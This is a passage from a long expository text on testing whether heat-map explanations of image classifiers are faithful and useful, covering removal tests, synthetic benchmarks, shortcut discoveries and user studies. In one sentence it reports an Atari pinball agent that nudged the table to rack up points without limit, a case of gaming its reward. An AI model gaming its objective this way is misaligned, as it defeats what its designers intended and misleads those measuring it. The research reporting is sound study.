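A network can easily guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing head. A map that marks a rectangle therefore scores far better than one that marks scattered pixels, although neither contains any information about a network. This is probably one reason speckled gradient maps do so badly on ROAR.

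Blurring a map can therefore improve its ROAR score. In 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues (three data sets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates), blurring improved the score 76 times. They cite the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that an operation that sees only the map cannot add information about the network. In their simplest counterexample, the label depends only on the first of two pixels, and the map shows which pixel the model relies on. Replacing it with a map that always ranks the first pixel higher removes all the information about the model, yet improves the score.

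*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) shows the same effect. Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps nearly removed the difference. A gain from blurring may be real, since averaging neighbouring values can reduce the error in a noisy map without adding information. But the score alone doesn't show whether the map is better or only blockier.

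### ROAD

The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, so ROAR paints over the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new network can then classify each image by which side is painted over, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the masks, which were black for removed pixels and white for the rest. With masks from some attribution methods, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

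The ROAD test (remove and debias) replaces missing pixels with a fill that is hard to spot, and it does not retrain the network. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at the corners each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values depend on each other, so a program solves the equations for all of them together.

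To find out whether it was more consistent, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods in several ways and computed the correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
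| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the order of removal determined which method ranked best. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important were. When the fill was an average of neighbouring pixels, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining made little difference with the neighbour average, and skipping retraining cut the time for one method from 4,686 seconds to 33.

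*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied ROAD to nine methods on satellite images of burn scars, and the nine ranked the same under both removal orders. Most of the differences in the middle of the ranking are smaller than the reported variability, though, so the agreement there may be luck. According to the paper, ROAD reduces the artefacts of removal but does not eliminate them.

A consistent test can still be wrong, and ROAD also gives better scores to maps that mark solid blocks. In 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues, blurring the map improved its ROAD score. This is probably because ROAD fills in removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours, which can restore a scattered pixel fairly well but turns a large hole into a featureless patch.

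### When a random map does as well

The fill used in a deletion test can decide whether a heat map beats random guessing. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps of a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. Because the network isn't convolutional, the results don't show how good Grad-CAM is on convolutional networks, but they are still informative about the deletion test.

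In a transformer, one can block a patch from the computation entirely, which Poolpol and colleagues call attention masking. They compared this with three ordinary fills: a "black" and a "white" far outside the range of real scans, and the lowest intensity in each scan. Lower deletion scores are better:

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
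| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout is a method for transformers that combines attention weights with gradients.) With black fill, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random map, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, it is 0.176 better. Grad-CAM's score hardly differs between the two columns, but the random map's score differs greatly. A few black squares anywhere in the scan are enough to disrupt the network's predictions, so with black fill a map can't score much better by marking the right squares.

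Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed-intensity fills in general, but their figures suggest that the problem is mainly the extreme black fill, since Grad-CAM clearly beats the random map with the other two. Without the row for the random map, a reader might take the 0.347 in the black column for a decent result.

The same study also found that part of a method's advantage can come from being given the class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its deletion score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475. A test on one class therefore puts methods that don't depend on the class at a disadvantage, and comparisons should account for this.

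The study used one data set and one network, which was right only 57% of the time. A heat map should be faithful even to a poor network, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but the fill may have a different effect in a better network. Attention masking isn't possible in a convolutional network, and the closest substitute that takes little compute is an interpolated fill. Adding a row for the random map takes almost no extra work.

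### Images with known answers

Another way to avoid the fill problem is to build images in which the relevant objects are known from the start. CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, pairs computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions about them. If the question is about the colour of the small cube, a network that answers correctly has to use the cube, and a good map should mark it. The same scene can also have a question about a sphere, so a map that always marks every object does badly.

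FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), uses computer-generated images of birds whose class depends on the combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. Because a program draws each bird, the researchers can redraw it without its beak, leaving no grey square or blurred patch, and record how the network's output changes. They can then compare the importance that a map assigns to each part with the effect of removing that part.

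Tests with known-answer images assume that the network uses only the objects counted as the answer. But to be sure that a cube is the only small one, a network may have to inspect the other objects, and a map that marks them would be right but score badly. Redrawing the image and measuring the effect on the network checks this assumption. Another check is to constrain the network, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did when they cut a VGG-16 off from the bottom of the image.

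The harder limitation is that a method may succeed on drawn birds, where the evidence consists of a few clean parts, but fail on photographs or X-rays, where it can be faint and spread out. A useful compromise is to plant a shortcut in real images, like the white square that Birchfield put in his automobile pictures. This leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and comparing the accuracy with and without the marker shows that the network depends on the marker.

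### Stability

A heat map should also stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Kindermans and colleagues tested this by shifting all the pixel values and adjusting the network's biases to compensate. A map can fail this test because of a poorly chosen baseline rather than the method itself, as happened with Integrated Gradients.

Small changes to the image are a more serious problem. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but the heat maps changed considerably. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that such alterations can even produce a heat map resembling one chosen in advance, such as that of an unrelated photograph, while barely changing the network's output.

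The score from the discussion of SmoothGrad, $S(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$, shows how this can happen. Its slope falls from 2 at $x = 0$ to 0 at $x = 0.00314$, although the pixel changes by less than one of its 256 brightness levels and the score by only 0.003. An image with 150,528 input values allows very many such changes.

Here the gradient correctly measures a slope that has changed. An unstable map can therefore still be faithful, but it is a poor guide to anything beyond the exact image it was made for. Stability doesn't show that a map is faithful either, since an edge detector's tracing and the maps of guided backpropagation are both very stable.

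Whether instability matters depends on how the heat map is used. A company that must submit heat maps to a regulator and controls the images could alter the images to hide its network's reliance on a forbidden feature. A researcher using ordinary photographs doesn't face this kind of manipulation, and can check for accidental instability by adding a little noise and recomputing the map.

### Localisation is a separate result

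Many studies still judge maps by their overlap with regions that people have marked. The pointing game counts how often a map's highest value falls inside the marked region. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that lies inside it. Both scores depend on the size of the region, since a map that peaks at a random pixel will hit a region covering 5% of the image 5% of the time.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show how differently localisation and faithfulness can behave. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Then they trained it again with an extra goal. If one flips or crops a slice, the new Grad-CAM map should match the flipped or cropped version of the old one. The training never used the tumour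 outlines. These are averages over five splits of the patients, with standard deviations:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 | higher |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | higher |
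| Deletion | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | higher |

The maps moved closer to the tumours, and the pointing-game score rose by about nine percentage points. Insertion improved, deletion worsened and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the spread between the splits, so they are weak evidence of a real change. Akter and colleagues therefore claim only that localisation improved without a consistent gain in faithfulness.

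These scores also call for caution because the second training produced a different network, and two networks can get different deletion scores for equally correct maps, as EITHER and BOTH show. If the new network relies on more redundant evidence, its deletion score will worsen and its insertion score may improve, which is the pattern in the table. Scores for random maps on each network would have helped to separate the effect of changing the network from any change in the maps' correctness.

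For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but Grad-CAM peaked on the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong area, or the networks may not have needed the tumour. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work on this data set had predicted the tumour type from other parts of the image, using cues such as which slice of the head the data set's makers had selected. If a network uses such cues, a faithful map should peak outside the tumour.

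The study covers one data set, one architecture, one heat-map method and one random seed. Beyond a few example pictures, it didn't measure consistency under flips and crops, which the extra training was meant to improve. Its results show that localisation can improve without faithfulness improving, but not how often the two change together.

### Which tests to combine

Some applied work already uses several tests. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) check the Grad-CAM maps of a small convolutional network with deletion, insertion and weight randomisation. They reason that each test addresses a different way a map can mislead. These three tests are a sensible minimum if the removal tests have proper controls.

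The randomisation test comes first because it takes little compute and a map that clearly fails it needs no further testing. A map fails if it stays the same when the network's weights are randomised or when it is computed for a different class. The test should use the map in the form people will see, signed or unsigned, and give a pass or fail rather than a ranking.

Maps that pass can then be tested by deletion and insertion, always on the network in question and with at least two fills, one of them interpolated. The controls should include random blocks and a blurred edge map as coarse as the heat map, since scattered random pixels are too easy to beat. A map that outperforms these controls under every fill has good support, but if it does so under only one, the result may be due to the fill. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) similarly argues for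 comparing methods across several settings instead of trusting one. ROAR is worth the computation mainly for finding out which pixels contain information about the label, which is a question about the data.

These tests measure how well a map ranks the evidence on average, but people often want to answer a more specific question, such as whether a network relies on a hospital's marker. The most informative test for that purpose follows Birchfield's design, in which one copy of the network is trained on images with a similar marker and another on images without it. The method should highlight the marker only for the first copy, even when both receive the same image.

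## What people learn about a model from its heat maps

A heat map can pass every test in the previous section and still not help the person looking at it. Researchers have used heat maps to discover that classifiers relied on a copyright tag or on the lettering on an X-ray. But in controlled studies, where participants were given a map and a task, the maps helped with some tasks, made no difference to others, and in one case made people less accurate.

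### Shortcuts found with heat maps

The best-known discovery concerns a Fisher vector classifier rather than a convolutional network. This kind of classifier summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and applies a linear rule to the summary. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared one with a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

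Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which the makers of the data set had not noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

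These edits would be good evidence of the shortcut even if the heat map were unfaithful. The map was useful because it suggested which of the many possible edits to try.

The convolutional network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learnt to use it. They missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes, and found it only with SpRAy, which automatically groups similar heat maps of a class so that people can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. Padding the images differently then strongly affected the network's output.

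In another example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, a network had learnt to play an Atari pinball game. Its heat maps highlighted a few scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers had to look at the games themselves to find out why. The network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, scoring without limit.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained convolutional networks in the same way as several published detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore predict the label from any consistent difference between the two sources. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

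The heat maps sometimes marked the lungs. But they also often marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders. Two experiments confirmed that some of these regions mattered:

- DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. A marker of the kind common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.
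- They moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, which also raised the odds. The networks had apparently learnt how the two sources tended to position their patients.

They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed side markers. The marker changes suggested the same shortcut, without the use of a heat map.

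DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, but their experiments don't measure this share. Half of the performance did not carry over to other hospitals. Some of the rest could come from shortcuts that do carry over, such as the patient's position, but nobody knows how much. Their practical advice, that good accuracy at a second hospital isn't enough to rule out a shortcut, doesn't depend on the exact share.

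### When nobody knows what to look for

Someone who sees a bright corner on a heat map still has to realise that the corner contains a tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether heat maps help people who don't already know which shortcut to look for.

They built the shortcuts themselves, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the linked class, and as normal if less than 10% switched.

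On tagged images, the networks that relied on the tag produced heat maps that marked it. Unfortunately, the maps of the normal networks tended to mark it too. This table gives the similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures) between each map and a picture that marks only the tag:

| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
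|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal network's map resembled the tag *more* than the other network's map did. SSIM is a crude measure, so a single pair of figures means little. But the two kinds of network have such similar scores throughout the table that a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it, unless one also knows what a normal network's map looks like. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

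Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw only the predictions gave the defective network a median rating of 4 in both groups. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3 in both groups, and gave the normal network a 4. The only median below 3 was the 2 that informed participants gave the defective network when they used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user chose beforehand.

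Adebayo and colleagues call the maps ineffective because participants did not reject the defective network. That is fair if rejection is the goal, but SmoothGrad did lower uninformed participants' ratings by a statistically significant amount. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

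### Predicting what the network will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its output on new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this ability with 1,150 online participants, about 720 of whom passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, usually with heat maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images without maps.

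There were three tasks, each with its own network. The first network told huskies from wolves, and its training data had led it to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second told apart two families of leaves that people can't distinguish by shape. The third was a standard ResNet-50, which often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. Colin and colleagues divided the participants' accuracy with maps by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain:

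| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Participants using Grad-CAM predicted the husky network's output correctly 84% of the time in the last round, compared with 63% without maps. No method helped on foxes. The best method also depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the least useful maps for huskies but among the most useful for leaves, perhaps because Grad-CAM's coarse blobs can separate an animal from snow but can't show a leaf's veins or edge.

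Colin and colleagues used the deletion score to check whether more faithful maps were more useful, and found a weak relationship that may even have been negative. They suggest a different explanation for the foxes. A heat map shows *where* the evidence is, but if it marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' shape, width or colour. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when these regions looked more alike.

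The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. The fox task used a single pair of species, which Colin and colleagues chose because the network often got it wrong. A study with twenty pairs of classes, ranging from very different to nearly identical, would be a much better test.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Doctors and other users often want to know whether to believe a particular prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants an image with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map (from Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's method, which finds the most important area of a fixed size), or the three most similar training images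 from the predicted class. One group saw a map from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph and has no access to the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

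The images were divided equally into ones the classifier got right, ordinary mistakes, and adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, participants who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw no map.

Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, participants with heat maps then reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for those who saw only the confidence and 80.8% for a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence. But the map of the most prominent object produced a similar gain, so the benefit needn't have come from information about the classifier. A map may simply help people find the object and compare it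 with the label.

Five researchers using Grad-CAM also did worse than six using similar training images (68.0% against 76.7%), but those groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about experts.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, on bird species and on ImageNet. They hid the class names, so that participants had to rely on the explanation. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether it was right. In another, they saw maps for four classes and had to pick the correct class, then the class that the network had predicted. The results for Grad-CAM were:

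| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's prediction out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who see an explanation tend to accept the prediction. But no group judged the predictions without a map, so the study doesn't isolate the map's effect, and people might have been just as trusting with no explanation.

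The other two rows are more informative. When the network was wrong about a bird, participants identified the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing (25%), but they identified the network's mistaken choice more than half of the time. The maps therefore gave them some idea of what the network had predicted but almost none of whether it was right. A faithful map can easily have this result, since it shows the evidence the network used whether the prediction is right or wrong.

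Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that scores small regions separately and predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total. Its maps are exact by construction, and participants only had to pick the reddest of four. They did this correctly 50.4% of the time on bird images the network classified correctly, but only 30.0% of the time on those it got wrong. So people can misread a heat map even when it is exact. Even so, participants wanted a model without explanations to be, on average, 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it, depending on how risky its use was.

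Across these results, a heat map seems to help when the possibilities a person is considering lie in different parts of the image. The snow and the dog do, so Grad-CAM helped with the husky network. A heat map can't distinguish a network that uses the shape of the ear from one that uses its colour, because both lie in the same place. Nor can location show whether a prediction is correct, and people who don't know dog breeds can't judge that themselves. When a shortcut is unknown, people often can't list the possibilities to compare.

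### Maps and lesions

In medicine, researchers can compare a heat map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat-map methods on chest X-rays, and later work cites their benchmark for the finding that small lesions are harder to localise. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) asks whether the maps are equally good for different patients. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a cancer. If heat maps are also worse for dense breasts, they are less reliable for patients whose mammograms are already harder to read.

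The study used 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion, 632 of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense ones, from 751 patients. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to separate malignant from benign lesions, and tested no network on a patient it had trained on. He then computed Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps.

Grad-CAM's peak fell on the lesion, or within 5 mm of it, in 44% of dense views and 58% of non-dense ones. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a random peak would hit slightly more often in dense breasts, which are smaller. A second score compares the whole map inside and outside the lesion:

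$$\text{energy lift} = \log_2 \frac{\text{average value inside the lesion}}{\text{average value in the rest of the breast}}.$$

A uniform map scores 0, and each additional point (Jaheen calls it a bit) means that the ratio doubles. (The full formula mixes in a little of a uniform map, to keep the score finite when the lesion gets nothing.)

The two groups also had different cancers. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the malignant lesions were calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, against 31.8% in the others. Maps of every kind were worse at marking calcifications than solid masses. Jaheen therefore adjusted the gaps for the type and size of the lesion, the size of the breast and several other differences, which he calls case mix. The table gives dense minus non-dense, so negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts:

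| Heat map | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | Energy lift | Energy lift, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Case mix thus explains about half of Grad-CAM's gap in hits and 81% of its gap in energy lift. None of the adjusted gaps in hits was significant after correction for multiple tests. Occlusion's remaining gap in energy lift was significant, but it came mostly from EfficientNet. When the adjustment was allowed to differ between the three kinds of map, that gap shrank to −0.24 and was no longer significant.

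The adjusted figures may not be the fair ones. If dense tissue hides masses more than it hides calcifications, density is one reason calcifications make up more of the cancers that doctors find in dense breasts, so adjusting for lesion type removes part of density's effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence, Grad-CAM's gap in energy lift was −0.51. Whatever the explanation, the unadjusted figures describe the maps that patients with dense breasts receive.

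### When the map is poor because of the classifier

A heat map may miss the lesion because the map is inaccurate or because the classifier doesn't use the lesion much. Jaheen's study is unusual in testing whether the classifier uses the lesion without relying on a heat map. He filled in the lesion and a 5-mm margin using the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score fell. He then subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The result is positive if the classifier relies on the lesion more than on other tissue.

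The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts than in other breasts. The difference was 0.34 on the scale of the class score, or 0.24 after adjustment (95% interval 0.02 to 0.46, which only just excludes zero). They were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an area under the curve of 0.755, compared with 0.820 in the others. An area of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking.

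Three more checks help to separate the explanations:

- A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without any classifier, was also worse in dense breasts, by 0.44 in energy lift. So the lesions there really do stand out less. The gaps of the three heat-map methods were larger than this, though after correction the difference was significant only for occlusion.
- When Jaheen gave the networks random weights, the gap disappeared, for Grad-CAM on all the networks and for Integrated Gradients on the ResNet. The gap therefore depends on what the networks had learnt.
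- In a version of the ROAD removal test, the pixels that the maps ranked highest affected the score more than those they ranked lowest in at least 94% of views. The maps were therefore usually faithful to some degree, even where they missed the lesion.

Together, these results are decent evidence that the poorer maps partly reflect the classifiers, in which case a better heat-map method wouldn't close the gap. However, filling a lesion with surrounding tissue may change the image less in a dense breast, where both are white. The score would then fall less even if the classifier relied on the lesion just as much. The study also used a single collection of digitised films in which radiologists had found every lesion, so the data don't include cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

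### The right object for the wrong reason

People more often make the opposite mistake of seeing a heat map on the right object and concluding that the network works for the right reason. *LungCraft* (2026), a system for diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans, is a recent example. Its Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on the outlined tumours, which the paper describes as "confirming the correspondence between computational attention and clinical reasoning". The overlap is encouraging, but it shows only that the maps highlight the right location, and clinical reasoning involves far more than looking at the tumour.

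The inference can fail at the first step, because the network may not use the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how confirmation bias leads people to accept a map that marks what they would have used. For most photographs, they would also accept the maps from the program in Nguyen and colleagues' study, which marked the most prominent object without any information about the classifier.

Asking experts to rate the maps doesn't avoid the problem. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a classifier of chest X-rays. They judged that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. But all 100 maps came from images that the network had classified correctly. Without ratings for its mistakes, we can't tell whether a plausible map is a sign of a correct prediction, and in the bird study people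 found the maps for wrong predictions nearly as convincing. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* had hospital physicians evaluate heat maps for grading prostate cancer, but it examined acceptance, and doctors could come to accept a tool without getting better at spotting its errors.

A network may rely on a shortcut even when a faithful heat map marks the right organ. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments revealed a bias in the database. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* identifies a possible shortcut in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays whose positive and negative images differ in sharpness and contrast. A network could pick up that difference from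 the lungs as well as the rest of the image, and its heat map would then mark the lungs.

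## Why the location of evidence does not reveal the computation

Even a perfectly faithful heat map can't distinguish a network that recognises signs of disease in the lungs from one that responds only to the sharpness of the picture there, since both use the lung region. A heat map gives one number for each location. It doesn't show which features the network detected there or how it combined them with features from elsewhere, and that combination determines what would have changed the result.

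### One map, many possible computations

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that correctly classified a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heat map marked the bird's head, mainly its black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the network used the colour of these parts or their shape. The map also shows little that is specific to flickers, because the maps for nearly all the birds marked the head or upper body.

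The two-patch networks show that a map also fails to reveal how a network combines evidence. When both stripes are fully present, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign 0.5 to each stripe for EITHER and for BOTH. Removing one stripe leaves the output of EITHER at 1 but lowers the output of BOTH to 0, so the map can't be used to predict the effect of removing a stripe.

Many other networks have this map too. Suppose that the output is 0 without stripes, 1 with both, $a$ with only the left one and $b$ with only the right one. The Shapley values are then

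$$\phi_{\text{left}} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 + b - a}{2}.$$

The two values in the map depend only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. Every network with $a = b$ therefore has the map (0.5, 0.5), including EITHER ($a = b = 1$), BOTH ($a = b = 0$) and a network that adds up the stripes ($a = b = 0.5$). A reader who assumes that each stripe supplied half of the output would be right only about the network that adds them up.

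If we can show or hide each of $n$ regions, a full description of how the output depends on them has $2^n$ entries, while the heat map has $n$. This gap widens as the number of regions grows.

### The husky and the flute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that a heat map can show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out, but objects that it contains no information about how the classifier uses the rest. She illustrates this with a photograph of a Siberian husky and two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. If the first explained why the picture might show a husky, the second would explain equally well why it might show a flute. She adds that researchers usually publish maps only for the correct label, so readers don't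 see that a map for a wrong label can look the same.

The example combines two complaints. The first is that maps for different classes look nearly identical. This can be a fault of the method, as with guided backpropagation, and class activation maps often differ between classes. The second, which applies to any heat map, is that the map doesn't show what about a region counted as evidence. If a better method marked the dog's eyes for "husky" and its muzzle for "flute", we still wouldn't know what about the muzzle counted as evidence for a flute.

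If anything, Rudin concedes too much, because the plain gradient and occlusion maps of EITHER can be blank even where the network uses the stripes.

She also argues that explanations of a complicated model "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model. This seems too strong for heat maps. An occlusion map that correctly records how far the score falls when each patch is hidden is incomplete, but nothing in it is false. People go wrong when they infer the rest of the computation from it. Her suggested term, "summaries of predictions", describes such maps better than "explanations" does.

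### What the impossibility theorem proves

EITHER and BOTH are only two networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask what happens to the output if one feature changes by up to $\delta$ while the others stay fixed. A user might want to know whether increasing the feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to it at all. The second question matters if the feature is, say, a pixel of a watermark.

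The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline, or minus its average output over the baselines if there are several. Linearity, in the sense used here, means that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the method gives each feature the same attribution as it would for that feature's function alone.

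With only one pixel, completeness leaves no choice. The attribution has to be the output at the pixel's value minus the output at the baseline. Take three networks with a single input $x$, a baseline of 0, and an image in which $x = 0.8$:

| Network | Output | At 0 | At 0.8 | Attribution | Effect of brightening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
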